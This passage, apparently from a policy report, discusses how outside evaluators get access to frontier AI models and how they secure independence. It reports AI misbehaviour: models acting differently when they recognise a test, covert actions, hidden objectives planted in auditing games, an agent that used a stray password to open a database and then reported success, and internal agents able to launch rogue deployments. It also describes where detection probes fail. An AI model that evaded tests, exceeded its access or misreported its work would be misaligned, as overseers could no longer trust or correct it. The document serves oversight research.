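| AL1, "best practice" | Outputs, chain of thought, checkpoints, versions without safety training, filters switched on or off | Outline of training topics, system prompt (the model's standing instructions), safeguards and their performance, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Adds token probabilities, fine-tuning, control over how the model draws tokens, filter responses | Adds tool settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
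| AL3, "more innovative" | Adds all activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, full access to filters | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The matching is the researchers' interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. They considered AL2 clearly feasible for developers. As far as they could tell, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

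The same label can cover different access in different papers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but places the raw chain of thought in AL2. An evaluator that reports "AL1 access" should therefore list what it received.

The levels were also meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, and none lists the logs of a developer's own agents at work. An evaluator could have everything in AL3 and never learn of the database incident if it happened only during internal use.

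### The case for going beyond black-box access

In 2024, when outside auditors of leading models worked almost entirely from outputs and brief public documentation, Casper and his co-authors argued that this was inadequate for several reasons. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also cannot examine the model separately from its filters. And a developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

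The paper's conclusions were more modest than its title. It recommended that auditors disclose what access they had, and argued that deeper scrutiny requires deeper access. In the same year, Cen and Alur (2024) defended black-box access as the necessary minimum in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They pointed out that black-box access yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works whatever the system's design and carries less risk than deeper access. They left open when auditors need more. The two papers are therefore compatible, but neither measured how much more an auditor finds with deeper access.

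By 2026, evaluation awareness had become a new reason to argue for deeper access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. It cites an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which an evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have done. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

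Apollo adds that the chain of thought alone misses much of a model's evaluation awareness. Anthropic found written signs of it in 0.8% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview, but analysis of the model's activations put unwritten awareness at 6.5%. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access to at least the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning and versions with reduced safeguards. If a developer steers its model to make a test seem real, Apollo wants evaluators to be able to do the same.

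Apollo's principle of parity is persuasive, even though Apollo tests models professionally and would benefit from better access, and its evidence on activations comes from a developer's internal work. If a developer relied on steering to conclude that its model was safe, an evaluator without steering cannot check that conclusion.

### What auditing games have shown

Researchers can measure the value of access with an auditing game, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early one in March 2025, using a model with a hidden objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, but a team that could only query the model through a programming interface (API) did not.

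The game shows that auditors can find a hidden objective if they have enough access, but it is much weaker evidence that they need that access. Even if half of all API-only teams would have found the objective, a single such team would fail half the time. The teams may also have differed in skill or luck. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result does not show which of the two an evaluator should press for.

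A much larger set of games suggests the opposite. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. There were two ways of teaching each behaviour, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and two methods of training the model not to confess. Every combination was used, which made 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

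With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box methods in which another model generated many varied prompts for the model being assessed. One had the assessed model continue raw text outside the chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. Another, taken from Marks et al., had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which raised success to 53.2%.

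White-box tools helped only with some models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Steering the model towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%.

These results weaken the claim that deeper access always helps, but they come from one agent's use of the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for evidence or failed to turn good evidence into a correct guess. A skilled human team might use activations better. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and developers have an interest in showing that access to outputs is enough.

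The successful "black-box" methods also required more access than a public chat window offers. To use them, evaluators need an interface that accepts raw text and lets them write part of the model's reply. Providing this is far less of a burden on the developer than sharing activations, so it is a sensible early request.

### Trading access against data and computing power

An evaluator who is refused deeper access might ask for more queries or more computing power instead. To find out when this works, Goyal, Cen and Ho trained thousands of probes on three audit tasks, varying access, queries and computing power together. Access ranged from the output alone, to probabilities or similar scores, to the model's hidden layers, which are the successive stages of its internal computation.

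The first task was to estimate how differently a small classifier treats two groups of people on average. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the quantity is a difference between average outputs. The rate of unauthorised actions in the example claim is also an average over outputs, so an evaluator should probably ask for more runs before asking for activations.

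The next task was to detect manipulation. The developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

When the probes saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction, they scored about 0.5 regardless of how much data or computing power they had. On average, access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added 0.05. With full access to the layers, the probes therefore scored about 0.69, which is still a weak test. More data stopped helping after about 100 queries per classifier.

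For lie detection, the researchers used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. One hidden layer, the one closest to the output, made most of the difference:

| Transcripts for training the probe | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

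On average, each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less. Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. Results differed between models. Probes given only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Mistral's was also the only model where more data could replace hidden layers.

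The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure chose an answer it would not otherwise give, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes learned to recognise the instruction to lie rather than lying in general. An evaluator looking for deception that nobody requested is closer to testing on these unfamiliar lies than to the original test.

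When lies are rare, even a probe with a good score can flag mostly honest replies. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If 1 reply in 1,000 is a lie, the probe will flag about 51 replies per 1,000, and only about one of them will be a lie.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that evaluators and developers can sometimes trade one resource for another. Charnock and colleagues had argued that different aspects of access generally can't substitute for one another, because some flaws, such as backdoors, remain very hard to find from outputs even with full documentation. The experiments support both views to some extent. Data can replace access when the outputs contain the answer, as in the fairness task. In the manipulation task, a single yes-or-no prediction contained no evidence of the swap, and no number of queries helped.

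The experiments are a long way from a real alignment assessment. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five input values, and the researchers had the right answers to train their probes on. An evaluator has no comparable labelled examples of a new model's real deceptions. The study's contour charts also show the best of 64 runs, which makes the probes look better than a typical run would, although other methods might outperform them. The study also did not vary access to weights, training data or chain of thought, which evaluators and developers often disagree about.

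### What developers fear

Trade secrets can leak even through limited access. Someone who collects enough token probabilities can work out details of a model's architecture. An evaluator that works for several companies may also carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to.

Developers also fear theft. A rival can train a cheaper imitation on a model's answers, so even black-box access carries some risk. In a report for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Hurel and her co-authors rate the power to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access. Someone with that power could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. They call their ratings indicative and base them partly on workshops with experts. Google supported the project. In one clear failure the report describes, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February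 2023, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

The evaluator's security is also a reasonable worry. Thieves stole METR's key for public models in March (METR, 2026). They used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. A stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards could have done far more damage. In August, after model activity at two testing partners went beyond its intended limits, OpenAI announced that it would review how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what isolation and monitoring it expects.

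Evaluators can reduce some of these risks themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

### Ways to give access without giving the model away

The simplest safeguard is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let the evaluator work through a restricted interface. Developers have tried this for parts of AL2, at various times letting outsiders fine-tune models, read token probabilities and adjust how a model samples tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given UK and US government testers several versions of their safeguards, along with details of how they work.

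Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called this the "preferred but currently unfeasible" format. METR has since done a limited version, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They worked on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, as Goyal, Cen and Ho point out. The visit is a precedent for examining a developer's evidence on site, but not for white-box testing.

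Confidential computing would go further by using special hardware to keep data encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip, so that people who run or use the machine cannot read it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes combining this hardware with a standard interface that gives evaluators measurements of the model's internal computations but never the raw weights. A controlled exit would limit what evaluators could take away.

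A daily limit on exports can be effective against theft of a model's weights because the weights are so large. If they fill one terabyte and the limit is 100 megabytes a day, copying them all would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The limit would not protect a training method that fits on one page, so someone also has to read what leaves. If the developer does this alone, it could block an unfavourable finding by calling it sensitive, and the contract should prevent that.

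The paper describes the underlying hardware as ready for use, but the interface for evaluators is still only a design that nobody has built or tested. Charnock and his co-authors add that such tools must become easier to use and more efficient for very large computations. For now, a developer can fairly say that no proven system gives outsiders full white-box access at low risk. That is a weaker reason to refuse the raw chain of thought, token probabilities or a supervised reading of internal logs, because developers have already given outsiders all three in some form.

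### Minimum access for each question

An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute by asking only for the access it needs to answer its question. How much it needs also depends on the terms it works under and on whether it has proof that the developer supplied the right model.

| Assessment question | Minimum access | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model take unauthorised actions on a set of tasks? | Outputs and tool logs from a fixed checkpoint and harness, with time for all planned runs | Behaviour on other tasks |
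| How likely is a rare action at one particular moment? | Token probabilities, or a very large number of repeated runs | The rate over whole tasks |
| Did the model know it lacked permission? | Raw chain of thought and tool logs | Reasons the model did not write down |
| Does good behaviour depend on filters? | The same model with its filters switched on and off | Whether the developer's internal agents run with the filters |
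| Does the model behave well because it recognises the test? | Raw chain of thought for written signs; activations and steering for unwritten ones | Whether the probes work on a new kind of deception |
| Has safety training hidden a tendency without removing it? | Earlier checkpoints, a version with reduced safeguards and fine-tuning | Whether fine-tuning created the tendency |
| Did training teach or reward the behaviour? | Relevant training data and records of what the developer rewarded | What the model actually learned |
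| How often do the developer's own agents misbehave? | Logs of internal use and incident records | Incidents that nobody logged |
| Did the developer leave out unfavourable results? | A full list of internal tests and a sample of the underlying logs | Tests missing from both |

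## Securing independence, publication rights and legal backing

The contract that gives an evaluator access also determines what it may tell the public. METR did its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic without such a contract. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR describing "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" and admitting that it did not yet have formal arrangements. By the end of 2026, both companies had signed agreements with METR and other evaluators, on very different terms.

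### Terms to settle before work starts

Once an evaluator's staff have begun work, they have little power to change the terms. The two sides should therefore agree on at least these questions in writing beforehand:

| Question | Term worth asking for |
|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the evaluator? | Somebody other than the developer; failing that, a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the findings |
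| What other business do the two sides have? | Public disclosure of contracts, shareholdings and free computing credit |
| What will the evaluator assess? | Named claims, models and dates, plus a right to follow unexpected leads |
| May the evaluator talk to staff? | Private interviews, and no retaliation against employees who take part |
| Who decides on publication? | The evaluator, after a review period with a fixed end |
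| What may the developer remove? | Only information on a closed list of grounds, with a reason for each cut |
| What may the evaluator say about refusals? | That the developer refused a request or cut a passage, and how this affects the conclusion |
| What happens if either side withdraws? | A public notice that the work has ended, and a right to publish the findings so far |

The scope of an alignment assessment is difficult to define. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies rarely make structured claims about safety that an outsider could clearly verify or falsify. She adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If a contract promises only "an assessment of alignment", the developer can later argue that it doesn't cover an agent's use of a password it came across during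 an internal task. It is safer for the contract to specify the claim being assessed, such as fewer than 1 unauthorised action in 1,000 agentic tasks, and the internal logs relevant to it.

A right to publish also needs a deadline for the developer's review. Without one, a developer could hold a draft for six months without vetoing it, and may have replaced the model by then.

The right to disclose refusals is a small concession for a developer but makes a large difference to readers. The evaluator can report that it asked for the internal logs and did not get them, which reveals nothing about their contents. In the disclosure games described earlier, a sender could hide bad news when its audience did not know whether any news existed. Readers who learn that the logs exist and that the developer withheld them have good reason to be sceptical.

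The withdrawal clause prevents a developer from quietly ending the work when the results look bad. It should also cover withdrawal by the evaluator and allow the evaluator to say why it left. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell an evaluator that left in protest from one that ran out of time.

On 14 October 2026 METR published its own proposals, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The same article reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company withholds some material from the public because it could help malicious actors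 or is commercially sensitive, like details of computing power and training. These are reasons to redact particular facts, but they do not justify giving a developer the right to approve an evaluator's conclusion.

Developers also need some protection against mistakes, since an employee may misremember an incident or an evaluator may misread a log. A short review period lets the developer correct such errors, provided the evaluator decides which corrections to accept.

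### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A two-year field experiment on industrial plants in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire and pay an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Even so, auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. This was often less than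 the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

All 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions entered the experiment. Half of the plants in each region, chosen at random, moved to a new scheme with four changes:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the scheme had picked for it at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool. It was high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
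3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. From the start of the second year, auditors knew that their pay would depend on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the same agencies also back-checked a random sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution under both systems.

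Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new scheme, the share of false reports was about 6%, 23 percentage points lower. Plants in the new scheme also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

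Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants that could not dismiss them than at plants that could. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and her co-authors found some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own in the second year. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

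### What carries over to AI evaluation

The Gujarat auditors were certified, had legal duties and could lose their licences, yet nearly a third of their reports were false. This is a good reason to distrust an arrangement that relies only on an evaluator's reputation. It is not evidence that AI evaluators sell favourable reports, and nobody has shown that METR or Apollo Research does.

Random assignment would be hard to copy at present. Any certified auditor in Gujarat could take the standard readings, but AI evaluators are few and specialised, so a lottery might send experts on biological weapons to look for scheming. More realistically, a public body or an industry fund could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each type of question and draw from it.

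Central payment is easier to introduce, but evaluators would still depend on developers for access. METR already does its risk assessments without payment, so a developer that dislikes the findings has no fee to withhold but can still decline to share its next model. Unlike most AI developers, plants in Gujarat could not keep their auditors out, because the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit.

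Back-checks like those in Gujarat can be partly adapted to AI evaluation. A second evaluator can rerun a random sample of the registered tasks on the same checkpoint or reread a random sample of transcripts. If the first evaluator misreported 10 transcripts and someone from another organisation rereads each transcript with a probability of 20%, the chance of rereading at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. This check can show whether the evaluator reported the tests accurately, but not whether the tests measure alignment. The Gujarat agencies could sample the same pollutant at the same place, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring alignment.

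Paying evaluators a bonus for accuracy would be risky if accuracy is judged by comparing their results with a second evaluator's. Two evaluators who use the same flawed test will agree, and both will earn the bonus.

The Gujarat regulator also acted on what it learned. It reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most. An honest report on an AI model may have much less effect if no authority has the power to act on it.

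### How a voluntary relationship shaped METR's report

METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 had better terms than most earlier work, and METR was unusually frank about the limits of those terms. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

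However, each company could withdraw without public disclosure until it approved the release of its non-public information. METR acknowledges that any of them could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. The published report would look the same whether four companies had started or five. There is no evidence of a fifth company, but readers cannot rule one out, and the company with the worst results would have had the most reason to leave. METR could make withdrawals visible by announcing the participants at the start, although some companies might then refuse to take part.

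Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. The summary at the top of the report says that no other important information was redacted, but that claim depends on METR's judgement of what was important. Readers who would have judged this differently can't tell what information they would have considered important was left out.

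METR offered the silent exit partly to keep good working relationships with the companies, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions for the same reason. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. METR says it sometimes left out weak unflattering claims, which is ordinary good practice. But an evaluator who needs a company's cooperation next year may begin, without noticing, to judge unflattering claims as weaker than flattering ones.

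METR stands by its conclusions. It judged that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but it did not think the agents could make such deployments highly robust. METR's relationship with the companies evidently did not prevent a serious finding. It is harder to judge how much detail was removed because of that relationship, since only METR and the companies have seen the private reports.

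### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

NDTV describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public. Those in the highest tier also get employee-like access, and their publication rights are similar to those of the middle tier.

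SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. Starting with a small project is reasonable when the two sides have worked together little, but it means SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval both to publish its review and to move up a tier, which gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable.

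Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions of the evidence. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) told French readers that the company would not be able to silence its evaluators, which holds for their conclusions but not for all of their evidence. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. It may also tell readers whether its findings depend on redacted material, as it did in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

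Excluding architecture could matter in an alignment assessment. If a new design did some of its reasoning in internal computations instead of in text, an evaluator would need to know this before treating a clean chain of thought as reassuring. METR could ask Anthropic for a yes-or-no answer on whether the model reasons this way, without seeing the design.

### Accenture and the objection to commercial ties

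Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was a business, the consulting firm Accenture. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI arm, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and carry out alignment assessments (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will work in similar roles for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.

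Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, citing its importance and urgency, but said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day the arrangement was announced, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They argued that a frontier AI company should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or tie any reward to its findings.

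Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help clients adopt Claude, Anthropic's model, so a damaging assessment of Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales. Under Anthropic's later criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could answer that, with annual revenue of around $70 billion, it does not depend on Anthropic's money. That answer is weaker for Faculty, a much smaller unit whose embedded evaluation work would come from AI developers.

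A large firm brings capacity that non-profits lack. The two companies' planned investment would come to at least $400 million a year if spread evenly. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. But if developers fund most of the growth in this field, firms that do business with them may end up doing most of the assessments.

Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have also questioned METR's independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says that it takes no money from the companies' executives either, and it planned to fund its work at Anthropic itself. This answers the objection about payment but not the one about personal ties. An evaluator can reduce that concern by publishing its staff's former employers and shareholdings and by keeping anyone with recent ties to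 a developer off assessments of that developer.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 cover a pilot phase. Depending on the assessment, the four assessors receive some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. They may also talk to the responsible staff, although how freely each assessor can do so is in dispute.

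Apollo Research published the most detailed terms. It will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, each with its methods, limitations and the questions it could not assess. thezvi quotes four claims that Apollo will examine:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such subversion;
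- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable.

These claims are much more specific than "the model is aligned", and the claim about internal use covers the kind of incident that a test of the released product would miss. For the first stage, OpenAI promised to provide Apollo with training records, flagged behaviour and the tools to run independent tests.

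Publication is more restricted. Besides the limits on using employees' statements, described earlier, OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can explain how refusals and cuts limit its conclusions, so a careful reader will at least know where evidence is missing.

| | Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | OpenAI pilot (Apollo) |
|---|---|---|---|
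| Access | Enough for a narrow investigation | Close to that of an internal risk assessment team | Selected models, data, records and staff for four claims |
| Approval to publish | Needed | Not needed | Needed in effect for staff statements that Apollo cannot confirm independently |
| Redactions | Part of Anthropic's approval | Narrowly defined; METR may challenge them publicly | Confidential information; not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

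thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot does not meet Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The same commentary reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. Since OpenAI calls this a first phase, the terms of the next one will be a better guide to whether it has dropped the pledge or is working towards it.

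### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews are useful only if employees feel safe giving them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

The three allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denies sharing any. Korbak said OpenAI gave him one reason, how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "To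 be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to revoke her access.

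OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in their open letter. OpenAI told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

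The public evidence does not settle the dispute. OpenAI has not released its investigation, and the former employees' accounts of what managers told them rely partly on unrecorded conversations. Both sides could also be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful work with an evaluator, and a company can enforce such a rule selectively.

The three feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its relationship with METR, but that has not happened. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and METR published the results on 22 October. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its assessors.

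They also warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, which could occur whichever account is true. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it, and may tell evaluators as little as possible. A contract between the developer and the evaluator can reduce this problem by listing what staff may share, naming the employees who act as contacts, and requiring the developer to tell the evaluator if it removes one of them during an assessment. The developer could still dismiss someone for a genuine breach.

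### What the law compels

Contracts depend on a developer's willingness to sign them. In a few places, the law now gives authorities or employees rights that a developer cannot refuse. The main measures are the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The non-binding White House accord of September 2026 is included for comparison.

| Measure | Who may see what | From | Penalty | Whistleblowers |
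|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can demand documents and access to general-purpose models, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate them | Duties on developers since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The EU Whistleblower Directive protects workers, former workers and contractors who report breaches |
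| EU Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office receives signatories' safety reports; outside evaluators test models, with exceptions | Published July 2025 | None of its own; companies use the Code to show that they comply with the Act | Signatories should not retaliate and should inform staff of their policy every year |
| California SB 53 | The public sees safety frameworks and transparency reports; a state office receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | Protects staff responsible for the most serious safety risks |
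| New York RAISE Act | The public sees safety frameworks; the state receives incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | No special rule; the state's general whistleblower law applies |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator with which the company agrees to work | September 2026 | None | No legal protection |

The AI Act contains the strongest power in the table. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. An expert appointed by the Commission would not need the developer's consent, and a developer that refused access could be fined. But an ordinary evaluator cannot invoke this power. It can only bring its concerns to the AI Office or to the Act's scientific panel,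 which can issue a formal alert.

The Code goes further on routine testing by committing signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. But a signatory may skip this if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator. Signatories also choose their own evaluators, as the Gujarat plants chose their auditors under the old system.

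SB 53 applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must state how much third-party evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but the law does not require an outside audit. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These rules give an evaluator some leverage if a company exaggerates the evaluator's role.

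The law requires a developer to report a model's deception only if the model deceived the developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agent that opened a database with a stray password and then reported success would probably not meet that standard. An evaluator who wants to know about such incidents must still obtain the logs by contract.

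SB 53 also lets a company cut material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must then say what kind of material it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Evaluators could copy this wording into their contracts and add that the developer must show them the full version.

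The whistleblower provisions of SB 53 protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients, so an employee who takes the same concern to METR would need to rely for protection on METR's contract with the developer or on some other law. New York's general whistleblower law covers former employees and independent contractors as well as current employees, but it too mainly protects reports to supervisors and public bodies.

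Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed rules for evaluators. SB 813 originally proposed that the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and that certification give developers a defence against some lawsuits. This would encourage developers to seek certification, but from the most lenient certifier unless the state supervised certifiers closely. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report their misconduct, and protection for auditors' employees who report it. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025. Evaluators should check the current text and status of both bills, and of Illinois's SB 315, before relying on them.

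The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal at the federal level, and it competes with a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi considers the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He mainly objects that it would override significant parts of state law, and for that reason he is not convinced it would be better than passing nothing. A company can reasonably prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, but if Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing its duties to report on internal use and its protection for employees, evaluators would again depend on contracts for both.

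## Checking that the tested model and the sample are the real ones

A contract can entitle an evaluator to test a named model and read the logs of its work, but it can't guarantee that the tested system is the one people use or that the logs, even if all authentic, are representative of the model's work as a whole. Ordinary engineering can cause either problem accidentally, so the evaluator needs checks that work whatever the cause.

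### Volkswagen's emissions software

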